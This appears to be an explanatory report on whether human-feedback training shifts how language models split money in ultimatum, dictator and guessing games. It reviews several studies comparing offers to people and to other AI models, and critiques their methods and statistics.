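# Whether human-feedback training changes how AI models negotiate with people

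## Human-feedback training and the question it raises for bargaining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers have used it, or a similar method, on most leading chat assistants since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People now ask these assistants how to split a sum of money or what to offer for a used car, and developers increasingly let the assistants make such decisions alone. A common suspicion is that training on human approval has made the models concede more to a human than to another AI. Testing this requires some knowledge of what the training rewards and of the small economic games researchers use to measure how much a model concedes.

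### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, so answering a question is just one way it might continue the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

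The standard way to turn the first kind of model into the second goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. In the first, supervised stage, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next came preference comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the winner of each pair. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Training fits these numbers so that

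$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count, so a score carries no information beyond which answer a rater would probably pick.

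Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the form that Lambert gives, with the prompt and answer written as above, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

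The objective is to find the model π whose answers earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the model as it stood when this step began. The drift term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than the old one did, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those answers. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to earn a higher score. Some penalty of this kind is necessary because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and without one, training will produce answers that score well but that people would find bad.

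The starting point π_ref is the model after supervised training on demonstrations, not the base model. If that training had already changed how the model divides money, the penalty would help preserve the change.

The whole procedure can change a model's answers substantially. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

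### What the raters judged

This procedure does not resemble a negotiation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers. In the sample that contractors sorted by use, 45.6% of prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. There was no category for bargaining. In the reinforcement learning step, each episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, with no opponent who could refuse an offer and no money at stake.

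The raters judged answers written for a person who had asked for help, and when they labelled the training data, their first criterion was helpfulness to that person. For the final evaluation, the team put truthfulness and harmlessness first and told raters to settle close calls by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The evaluation instructions also counted kindness and respect towards "other humans" as part of being harmless. Training on ratings made under such instructions might teach a model to favour kindness to people, but this wording applied to the evaluation, not the training labels.

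Any effect on bargaining is therefore a side effect, and researchers have to show that it exists. Such side effects do occur. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Learned habits can also extend well beyond the prompts used in training. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training data.

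It is much less clear whether RLHF makes models bargain harder or softer. A rater judging advice to someone selling a bicycle ought to prefer the advice that gets the seller more money. By that reasoning, RLHF should make a model bargain harder for whoever is asking, which is the opposite of what many people suspect.

RLHF is now only one part of assistant training. Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Many current models also get reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program, not a human rater, verifies the answer. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million supervised examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through large-scale training on checkable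 problems before a final round that mixed in general preferences. In several recipes from 2026, developers train a set of specialist models and then teach one final model to match them all. The companies behind the leading assistants do not publish full details of their training.

"Tuned" can therefore include training other than RLHF. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses "aligned" for models that have typically been trained on supervised examples and with RLHF or DPO. Comparing such a model with its base measures the combined effect of these steps. Attributing a difference to the preference step requires a comparison with a checkpoint from just before that step.

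### The games

This research relies mainly on the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say $100. The other, the responder, accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this would offer next to nothing. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), however, cites reviews of human experiments in which proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, with an even split the most common choice.

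A few lines of text are enough to present the game to a language model. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) contain the rules and require the model to name one concrete amount as proposer, or the smallest amount it would accept (its acceptance threshold) as responder.

A large offer in the ultimatum game may come from generosity or from caution about being refused. The dictator game removes the second motive because the recipient cannot refuse. The difference between a player's offers in the two games therefore roughly measures how much the threat of refusal raised the offer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on ten leading models, and only five offered more when the recipient could refuse. Caution is a poor explanation for the other five models'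 offers. Experimenters can also vary how much the recipient gets from each dollar given. In one dictator prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the other player receives four dollars for every dollar the model gives up.

In the trust game, the sender starts with some money, say $10, and may send any part of it to the receiver. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender sends all $10, the receiver gets $30, and the sender profits only if the receiver returns more than $10. A large transfer can therefore be an investment made in the hope of profit. The receiver's choice is easier to interpret because, in a game played once, the receiver earns nothing by returning money.

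Price haggling is closest to ordinary commerce. Each side has a reservation price, which is the lowest the seller will take or the highest the buyer will pay. If these are $60 and $100, any price in between leaves both better off, and the parties are dividing $40. At $70, the seller gains $10 and the buyer $30. In the version that Shapira and colleagues use to study human choices, buyer and seller take turns naming a price. The other side can accept it, reject it and name the next price, or walk away and trade with an outsider at no gain. A soft negotiator can end up with a worse price or concede too early, and the two sides have some opportunity to persuade each other as they talk.

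### Principal and counterpart

A model that negotiates often has people on both sides. In a scenario from *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), Participant A lets a language model decide how much to offer Participant B, from $0 to $10. A is the principal, the party the model acts for, and B is the counterpart, the party on the other side. Each extra dollar for B is one less for A, so a general instruction to be good to people does not determine how much the model should offer.

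Anthropic uses "principals" in a similar sense for its Claude models, and lists the company, the operators who build on its service and the end users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks for helpfulness to "the people it works with or on behalf of", which clearly covers Participant A but may not cover Participant B. The distinction is even less clear when the counterpart types into the user's part of the chat template (the markup that separates speakers). Sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever is speaking, may then lead the model to favour the counterpart over the person it represents.

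Araujo and Uhlig vary the two roles separately. In some of their prompts the model divides money "between yourself and a person", in others between itself and "another artificial intelligence model". A second set has a human user asking for advice on the same split, again with either a person or an AI on the receiving end. The words that identify the other side are the counterpart label, and they make it possible to define the quantity at issue:

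**human–AI gap** = what the model gives a counterpart labelled a person − what it gives one labelled an AI, all else equal.

A positive gap means that offers to people are higher. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* uses prompts that mention only "the other player", so they produce an offer, but no gap can be calculated.

A test of whether a model treats people and AIs differently has to hold constant the principal, the party the model bargains for, because an experiment that changes the principal and the counterpart together can't separate their effects. Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two Meta models they tested, show how much the principal matters. When the model plays for itself with $10 at stake, it gives an AI practically everything and a person about 80%, roughly 22 percentage points less. When it advises a human user, the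 estimates are about 10% for an AI and 25% for a person, 15 points more.

### Three claims that sound alike

Calling a model generous to everyone means comparing its offers with an outside standard, such as an even split or what human proposers give. Polachek and colleagues found that four of their ten models were consistently more generous than people. That comparison doesn't show whom the models favour. Llama 3.3, for example, was extremely generous when playing for itself but had a negative gap.

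A model can be more generous to people than to other models and still be stingy with both. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model in the Araujo and Uhlig sample, offers an AI about 7% and a person about 18% when it plays for itself with $10 at stake. Both offers are far below what human proposers give.

Showing that training caused the pattern requires subtracting the base model's gap from the tuned model's. Araujo and Uhlig name RLHF as the likely source of the very high offers and suggest that it over-corrects for politeness, but they tested no base models, so this explanation is for now a conjecture. In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", which suggests that the models overestimate the chance of refusal.

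The training objective itself indicates what would have to be true for the conjecture to hold. Compare a generous offer *g* with a tight one *t*. For the model that exactly maximises the objective,

$$\frac{\pi(g\mid x)}{\pi(t\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t\mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,g)-r(x,t)}{\beta}\right)$$

so training multiplies the starting odds of generosity by a factor that depends on how far the reward model prefers it. If that preference is equally strong whoever receives the money, the factor is the same for people and for AIs, and the model becomes more generous to both. Only a reward that favours generosity more when a person receives it teaches a new distinction between them. Real training stops short of the exact maximum and includes few bargaining prompts, so in practice the distinction would have to carry over from other kinds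 of request.

Even an impartial reward can widen the gap in percentage points between how often a model makes generous offers to people and to AIs. Suppose the starting model makes the generous offer to people 10% of the time and to AIs 5% of the time, and training multiplies both odds by 7.4 (a one-point score lead with β at 0.5). The rates become about 45% and 28%, so training widens the model's existing gap in favor of people from 5 points to about 17.

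## What models offer to people and to other models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with six tuned models is the most direct measurement so far of the gap between what models offer people and what they offer other AIs. When the models played for themselves, four offered people more than AIs and two offered people less.

### The design

The six models are GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B (released in 2023), and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training it to imitate the larger model's answers. All except GPT-5 mini ran on a consumer laptop, with Gemma in a compressed version.

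Each model received four proposer prompts, in which it either played for itself or advised a user, and the responder was either a person or an AI. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, which makes 16 situations. Every repetition started from an empty context, so no answer could influence the next. The model had to write a short rationale, then the amount to keep and the amount to give. In four matching prompts, it had to state the smallest share it would accept or advise the user to accept.

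Within each pair, the proposer prompts differ by little more than the counterpart label, although when the model plays for itself, the phrase "another artificial intelligence model" is also a cue that it is an AI. The prompts differ more between pairs. In the advice prompts, the split is described as an "economic problem" and the question is what the user should propose, while in the others the question is what the model proposes. A model that offers less when giving advice may be protecting the user's money, or the mention of economics may have steered it towards the textbook answer.

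Araujo and Uhlig report repeating each situation 50 times, after an initial 100 repetitions showed that answers hardly varied. Fifty repetitions would yield at most 800 offers per model, but their regressions use up to 1,600, so they apparently kept the 100-repetition runs for most models. They discarded incomplete answers and those in which the two amounts did not add up to the total, keeping all 1,600 of Gemma's offers but only 1,200 of Llama 3B's. If a model gave more unusable answers in some situations than in others, comparing its averages means comparing unlike sets of answers.

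### The gap when a model plays for itself

Across all situations GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the money on average and Llama 3B offered 67.9%, with the other models in between. To separate the influences on each model's offers, Araujo and Uhlig fitted a regression of this form:

$$\text{share offered} = a + b\,s + c\,A + d\,H + e\,(A \times H)$$

Here *s* is 0 for $10 and rises by one with each tenfold increase in the stake. *A* is 1 when the model advises a person and 0 when it plays for itself, and *H* is 1 when the responder is a person and 0 when it is an AI. The human–AI gap is therefore *d* for a model playing for itself and *d* + *e* for a model giving advice.

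| Model | Average share offered | Gap when playing for itself (points) | Gap when advising a person (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1% | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +15.0 | +0.6 |

The six gaps for models playing for themselves average about 8 points in people's favour, but few of them are close to that average. Their small standard errors, between 0.7 and 1.8 points, make the gaps look more precise than they are. Most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time they saw the same prompt, so a hundred repetitions carry little more information than ten. The standard errors measure how consistently a model answers one wording of the question, not how its answer would change with a different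 wording.

The gap also depends heavily on the amount of money. A fuller regression lets it vary with the stake and fits much better for several models. For Gemma, the share of variation explained rises from 40% to 89%. Its coefficients imply these gaps, in percentage points, for models playing for themselves:

| Model | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | −4 | +12 | +28 | +44 |
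| Gemma 3 27B | −39 | −18 | +3 | +24 |
| GPT-5 mini | +8 | +10 | +12 | +13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13 | +26 | +39 | +52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +21 | −11 | −43 | −75 |
| Mistral 7B | +21 | +17 | +13 | +9 |

These figures are points on a fitted straight line, not averages of actual answers, and some of the underlying offers are impossible values above 100%. The changes of sign are still too large to ignore. As the stake grows, DeepSeek and Gemma go from offering people less than they offer AIs to offering them more, and Llama 70B does the reverse. In the simpler regression, which assumes the same gap at every stake, Llama 70B offered a person about 22 points less than an AI at $10. In the better-fitting one, it offers a person more at $10 and less only at larger stakes.

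According to the fuller regression, DeepSeek offers a person half the money at every stake, while its offer to an AI falls from about half at $10 to about 6% at $10,000. The gap widens only because the offers to AIs shrink, so a positive gap can be misleading if read as generosity towards people. DeepSeek may simply be applying the human norm of an even split when the prompt mentions a person.

Llama 70B's apparent generosity to AIs may instead come from misreading the answer format. The prompt says the model has $10 "to distribute", and the answer format uses the same word for the amount given away. A model that entered the whole $10 under that heading and zero under "keep" would pass the check on the total and count as perfectly altruistic. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the rationales that the very high offers are not errors. They may be right, but a rerun with a clearer heading, such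 as "amount for the other player", would be easy and would remove the doubt.

### The gap when a model gives advice

Most of the models offer less when the money belongs to a user. Averaged over human and model responders, the share offered drops by about 72 points for Llama 70B, 13 for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for Llama 3B. It hardly changes for Gemma and Mistral. We would expect roughly this pattern from training that rewards helpfulness to the person asking, but the words "economic problem" in the advice prompts could also cause the drop.

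For three of the models, the human–AI gap also nearly disappears. GPT-5 mini's gap shrinks by 7.9 points, from 10.7 to 2.8. The gap shrinks by 31.1 points for Llama 3B and 14.5 for Mistral, which leaves both within about a point of zero. If these models had acquired a general tendency to favour people, it should have persisted after the change of role, because the counterpart is still a person. On this evidence, they favour people mainly when the money they give away is nominally their own and so belongs to nobody.

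The three results are not equally solid. Mistral's gap stays below one point at every stake. GPT-5 mini has little room for a gap because it advises users to offer an AI about 1% and a person only a few points more. Llama 3B's small figure is an average of large opposite effects. In the fuller regression, its advice favours the AI by 15 points at $10 and the person by 20 points at $100.

The gap between offers to people and offers to AIs widens when DeepSeek and Gemma give advice. DeepSeek tells users to offer a person about half and an AI about 10%, whatever the stake. Gemma tells users to offer a person almost nothing, but the offer it recommends to an AI rises from almost nothing at $10 to about 86% at $10,000. I know of no theory of politeness, fairness or strategy that would predict this.

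### What the models accept

A model that is soft on people should show it as a responder too, by settling for less when the proposer is a person. The average acceptance thresholds are 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 70B, 12% for Gemma, 16% for DeepSeek, 36% for Llama 3B and 47% for Mistral. With the model again playing for itself, a human proposer changes them as follows, in the regression that allows for both roles:

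| Model | Change in offer when the responder is a person | Change in acceptance threshold when the proposer is a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | +20.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | −25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.3 |

A model that was softer on people than on AIs would have a plus in the middle column, for offering people more, and a minus in the right-hand column, for accepting less from them. No model shows both. Llama 3B offers people far more than it offers AIs, but it also demands far more from them. At $10, it would accept 14% from an AI but would require 58% from a person. Llama 70B offers people less than it offers AIs and would accept almost any offer from them.

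The matching signs suggest that the word "person" changes what a model treats as a normal split, both when it makes an offer and when it responds to one, and does not make it more yielding. Six models are too few to establish this. Mistral's change in threshold is indistinguishable from zero, and DeepSeek and Llama 3B produced only 710 and 597 usable thresholds. The pattern is still evidence against the idea that these models generally concede to people.

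### The reasons the models give

The most common argument for a generous offer in the rationales is that the responder might refuse. Many rationales recommend giving up part of the surplus to make acceptance more likely, and they mostly mention fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. Others argue that a large offer is safest because the responder's preferences are unknown. For this reason, Mistral recommends that a person facing an AI keep $1 and give away $9. GPT-5 mini more often reasons that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, and offers 1%.

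Fear of refusal can explain an offer of 40% or 50%, but it is a poor reason to offer 90%, because hardly anyone would refuse half the money and hold out for 90%. The models also make clear errors in their rationales. In several, they describe the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although both players get nothing if the offer is refused. In others, they recommend tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round.

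Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's rationale doesn't show how it arrived at its offer. Models kept using the language of fairness even where they had moved away from equal splits. Similarly, in earlier work on advice, *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) found that the altruism in GPT-3.5's suggestions did not respond to strategic risk. By contrast, Polachek and colleagues report that the full DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, explicitly works out how little it can offer without being refused, and most often offers one rupee. The distilled version in Araujo and Uhlig's sample offers a third of the money on average, so even closely related models can behave differently.

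### The money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gives up. They assume that a person accepts any offer of 25% or more and refuses anything lower. For AI responders, they use the model's own average threshold in the same situation. With $10 and a human responder, a proposer can keep at most $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 keeps a third less than that maximum, and one who offers $2 gets nothing because the offer is refused.

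On this measure, most models playing for themselves lose more against people than against AIs. The loss rises from 8% to 60% for GPT-5 mini, from 65% to 80% for Gemma, from 47% to 77% for Llama 3B and from 11% to 65% for Mistral. Llama 70B loses about 96% against either, and there is no comparison for DeepSeek. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the larger losses against people may mean training has over-corrected.

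The forgone-payoff measure does not distinguish a low offer that is refused from an overly generous one that is accepted. Llama 3B and Mistral lose money to people by giving too much. GPT-5 mini's offers to people average only about 18%, well under the assumed acceptance threshold of 25%, so most of its loss comes from refusals. The same is true of Gemma. These two models would earn more by offering people more, so excessive politeness does not explain their losses. The result also depends on treating the threshold as a sharp cut-off, whereas real people refuse low offers with varying probability. In the abstract of the revised version, Araujo and Uhlig no longer list the forgone payoff among their three main results.

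### Newer models

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) replicated the study with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, using the same four situations and four stakes. All five models offered between 30% and 47% on average, close to what people offer, and the extreme splits in the original study did not recur. Each model offered 4 to 25 points more when the responder was a person. The models also bargained harder when acting for a person, raising the minimum offer they would accept by 11 to 26 points.

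Gu's study is better evidence for a positive gap than the original experiment, because the direction is the same in all five products, which are assistants that people use. However, ten repetitions of 16 situations on five models should produce 800 offers, but Gu counts 6,832. Like the original, the study also depends on a small set of prompts, so the models may agree partly because they were given the same wording.

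Polachek and colleagues tested several recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not vary whether the counterpart was a person or an AI. When they added a sentence to some prompts telling the model to decide as a human would, offers rose for seven of the ten models. The word "human" described the proposer, not the recipient, so kindness towards a human counterpart can't explain the increase. Mentioning humans may itself move a model towards the splits it associates with them, and some of the gap between offers to people and offers to AIs could arise in the same way.

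Results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation in economic games differs between providers and between model generations, so a gap measured on Mistral 7B is weak evidence about a current assistant.

### Whether RLHF over-corrects

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF over-corrects, and they compare this to an "alignment tax", the loss of ability from training a model to be a helpful assistant. They can't test the idea without base models, and they don't say which of the six models received RLHF rather than supervised training alone. The distilled DeepSeek model learned to imitate R1's answers, so any preference training behind its offers may have been applied to R1.

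The pattern of offers also fits the training explanation poorly. Over-correction for politeness could make a model generous to everyone, which would account for Llama 70B's generous offers to other AIs. It would not explain why the same model offers people less than AIs at most stakes, or why Gemma's gap changes direction between $10 and $10,000. Training might interact with the stake and the role in ways nobody has worked out, but an explanation that can fit every positive and negative gap in these tables predicts very little.

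Gu also attributes the newer results to RLHF, suggesting that successive rounds of training have moved offers towards human norms and led models to behave as if they were human. The other paper attributes extreme generosity to RLHF, whereas Gu attributes the removal of extremes to more of it. Both explanations could be true of different training recipes, but Gu tested no base models either.

A simpler possibility is that models copy people's habit of offering less to AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants bargain over 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could close a deal. The screen marked each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was a person and nobody saw their own label. Players' opening offers were 0.73 points higher (about 6% of the total) to opponents marked Human than to those marked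 AI. In mixed groups, players marked AI earned about 18% less per round. The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human.

The size of that difference doesn't transfer directly to the ultimatum game, because Godazgar and colleagues used a game with three players, in which any player could be left out. They also can't say how much of the difference comes from expectations about how an AI bargains and how much from a lower regard for AIs. But if people write about machines the way these participants treated them, a model could learn to offer AIs less just by predicting human text. The gap should then already be present in the base model, whereas over-correction implies that it appears or grows with tuning.

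## When a different offer to a person is simply good strategy

A model that cared only about its own payoff would still offer people more than machines if it expected people to refuse low offers more readily. A positive human–AI gap can therefore appear even when the model has no regard for people.

### The best offer to a responder who may refuse

Let *x* be the share offered and *p(x)* the probability that the responder accepts it. A selfish proposer who is indifferent to risk chooses *x* to maximise

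$$(1-x)\,p(x)$$

that is, the share it keeps times the chance of keeping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept offers of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% with probability 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while a machine accepts anything from 10% up. The proposer's expected payoffs, as fractions of the sum, are then:

| Offer | Chance that a person accepts | Expected payoff against a person | Expected payoff against the machine |
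|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best offer to a person is 40%. Raising the offer from 30% to 40% reduces the proposer's share by a seventh but increases the chance of acceptance by two sevenths. Raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the share by a sixth and increases the chance by only a ninth. Offering the machine more than 10% gains the proposer nothing, so the best offer to it is 10%. A proposer maximizing only its own expected payoff would therefore offer a person 30 points more than it offers the machine.

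If the proposer instead expected the machine to refuse anything under half, its best offer to the machine would be 50%, and the gap would reverse to −10 points. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models rejected low offers unless their instructions told them to maximise money. The acceptance thresholds in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment ranged from almost nothing to nearly half, and a proposer told only that it faces "another artificial intelligence model" can't tell which threshold to expect. Strategy could thus explain a gap in either direction, so offers alone can hardly rule out a strategic explanation.

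Forecasts of people are easier to get because decades of experiments have been published. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) cites studies in which people are less likely to accept offers below $3 out of $10. In its own experiment, GPT-4 impersonated a human called Jerry, and the answers were used to train an artificial responder, which learned to refuse offers below 20%. When that responder played with a proposer, they settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder, the least it would accept.

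Language models could produce such forecasts early on. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), models completed the responder's decision for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, and one model's acceptance rates closely matched those in human studies. The rates also varied with the players' titles and surnames. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. A selfish proposer who believed these rates would expect a $2 offer to earn $4.80 on average in the first pairing and $1.60 in the second. If a title and a surname can change a forecast that much, describing the responder as a "person" or an "AI" presumably can too.

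### Separating the forecast from the offer

The direct method is to ask. An experimenter can have the model estimate how likely a person is to accept each possible offer, repeat the question for an AI, and work out the best offer implied by each set of answers. Write *x* for the actual offer and *x\** for the best one, with H for a person and A for an AI. The gap then splits exactly:

$$x_H - x_A = (x^*_H - x^*_A) + \big[(x_H - x^*_H) - (x_A - x^*_A)\big]$$

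The first term is the strategic part of the gap, which the model's own forecasts justify. The bracketed term is how much further the model overshoots its best offer with people than with AIs. If a model with the forecasts in the table offered a person 50% and an AI 10%, the gap would be 40 points, of which 30 would be strategic.

The other 10 points could come from a small miscalculation or a dislike of risk rather than kindness. Offering 50% instead of 40% costs the proposer only 0.04 of the sum on average, so the error need not be large. A cautious but entirely selfish proposer might also value money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. That proposer would offer half, because keeping a certain half is worth 0.707 and a 90% chance of keeping 60% is worth 0.697.

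Asking a model to predict its opponent's behavior can also change how the model plays. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek against programmed opponents, choosing between two moves and winning or losing a point each round. In one version, the model had to write down the opponent's likely strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against an opponent that models how its rival learns, this raised GPT-5.4's score as the hider by 9 points a match but had no clear effect when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, playing a simpler opponent, lost 27 to 32 points a match in the same format. The Qwen comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways, but it would still be better for a bargaining experiment to collect forecasts and offers in separate conversations.

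A different approach is to state in the prompt that the responder, whether a person or an AI, accepts any offer of at least 20%. A selfish model should then offer both 20%. If a model still offers the person more, the risk of refusal can't be the reason, provided the model understood the rule and took it at face value. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a similar method in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. The prompt gave the other players' average contribution, so the model could respond to it without having to predict it.

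Experimenters can also replace the other player with a script. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) did this in a three-turn ultimatum game, in which the second player makes the last proposal and the first accepts or refuses it. GPT-4 played first, and the experimenters tested its response to every possible proposal from the second player. It played the ordinary game much as theory prescribes for a selfish player, but did not fully do so in the three-turn game.

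A study of the human–AI gap would have the script respond the same way over several rounds, whether the counterpart was labeled a person or an AI. If offers to the "person" and the "AI" differed at first and then converged, the early difference probably came from expectations. A lasting gap would be harder to interpret, because some models barely learn within a game. In Teo's simulations with Qwen 2.5 models, contributions to the pot stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas human contributions fall, and the models did not hold back money even in a round announced as the last. The study is a working draft on one family of models, but a similar model might keep offering people more only because it never revised its initial expectations.

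### A game with nothing to give away

The effect of expectations is easiest to see in a game where no move is generous, such as "guess two-thirds of the average". Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, they average 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Another round of the same reasoning gives 15, and repeating it leads to 0, where nobody can gain by changing their guess. A high guess therefore reflects only a forecast that the others will guess high.

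Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, put this game to 28 tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three prompts differed in a single phrase: the model was "playing against humans", "against other AI models" or "against AI models like you". Each asked how the model would approach its guess strategically, and wanted the reasoning before the number. With 50 repetitions per prompt, that made 4,200 trials. These are the median guesses of some of the models:

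| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classes 21 of the 28 models as "self-aware". Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, whether or not the AIs were described as "like you". By Kim's own significance tests, two more models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version, also guessed lower against other AIs than against humans. They missed the "self-aware" label only because describing the AIs as "like you" did not lower their guesses further. So 23 of the 28 models expect different play from people and machines.

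Kim concludes that these models have strong priors that humans are inferior at strategic reasoning. But the models may just be forecasting people fairly well. According to Teo, first guesses in the original human experiments cluster near 37, so the best guess would be two-thirds of that, or about 25. Against such a group, a model that guessed 20 would be slightly low, and one that guessed 0 because it assumed everyone was fully rational would usually lose.

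The claim of self-awareness goes well beyond the evidence. Kim's introduction rightly distinguishes a general stereotype, that AIs are more rational than people, from a model's reasoning about its own decisions. But the classification merges the two, because a model counts as self-aware if it guesses lower against AIs than against humans, so long as its guess doesn't rise again when the AIs are described as "like you". Twelve of the 21 models have a median of 0 against both kinds of AI, so their medians show only the stereotype. Only eight have a lower median when the opponents are "like you". Averages do fall slightly in 20 of the 21, which is some evidence that the phrase matters. However, the phrase also implies that the opponents are alike and good at following the same argument, which is useful information for any player, self-aware or not.

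People show the same pattern, so it can arise without any awareness of being a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), the same subjects played a number-choosing game for money against other people and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. People and models may both be drawing on the same popular idea of how computers behave.

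Kim acknowledges that the findings may depend on the prompts' phrasing, but tested no alternatives. The published prompt has "other AI models", while the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". If the prompt included "advanced", the model was told that its opponents were skilled. The prompts also encourage the model to use the label ("Considering you're playing against humans"), whereas the ultimatum prompts only mention the counterpart.

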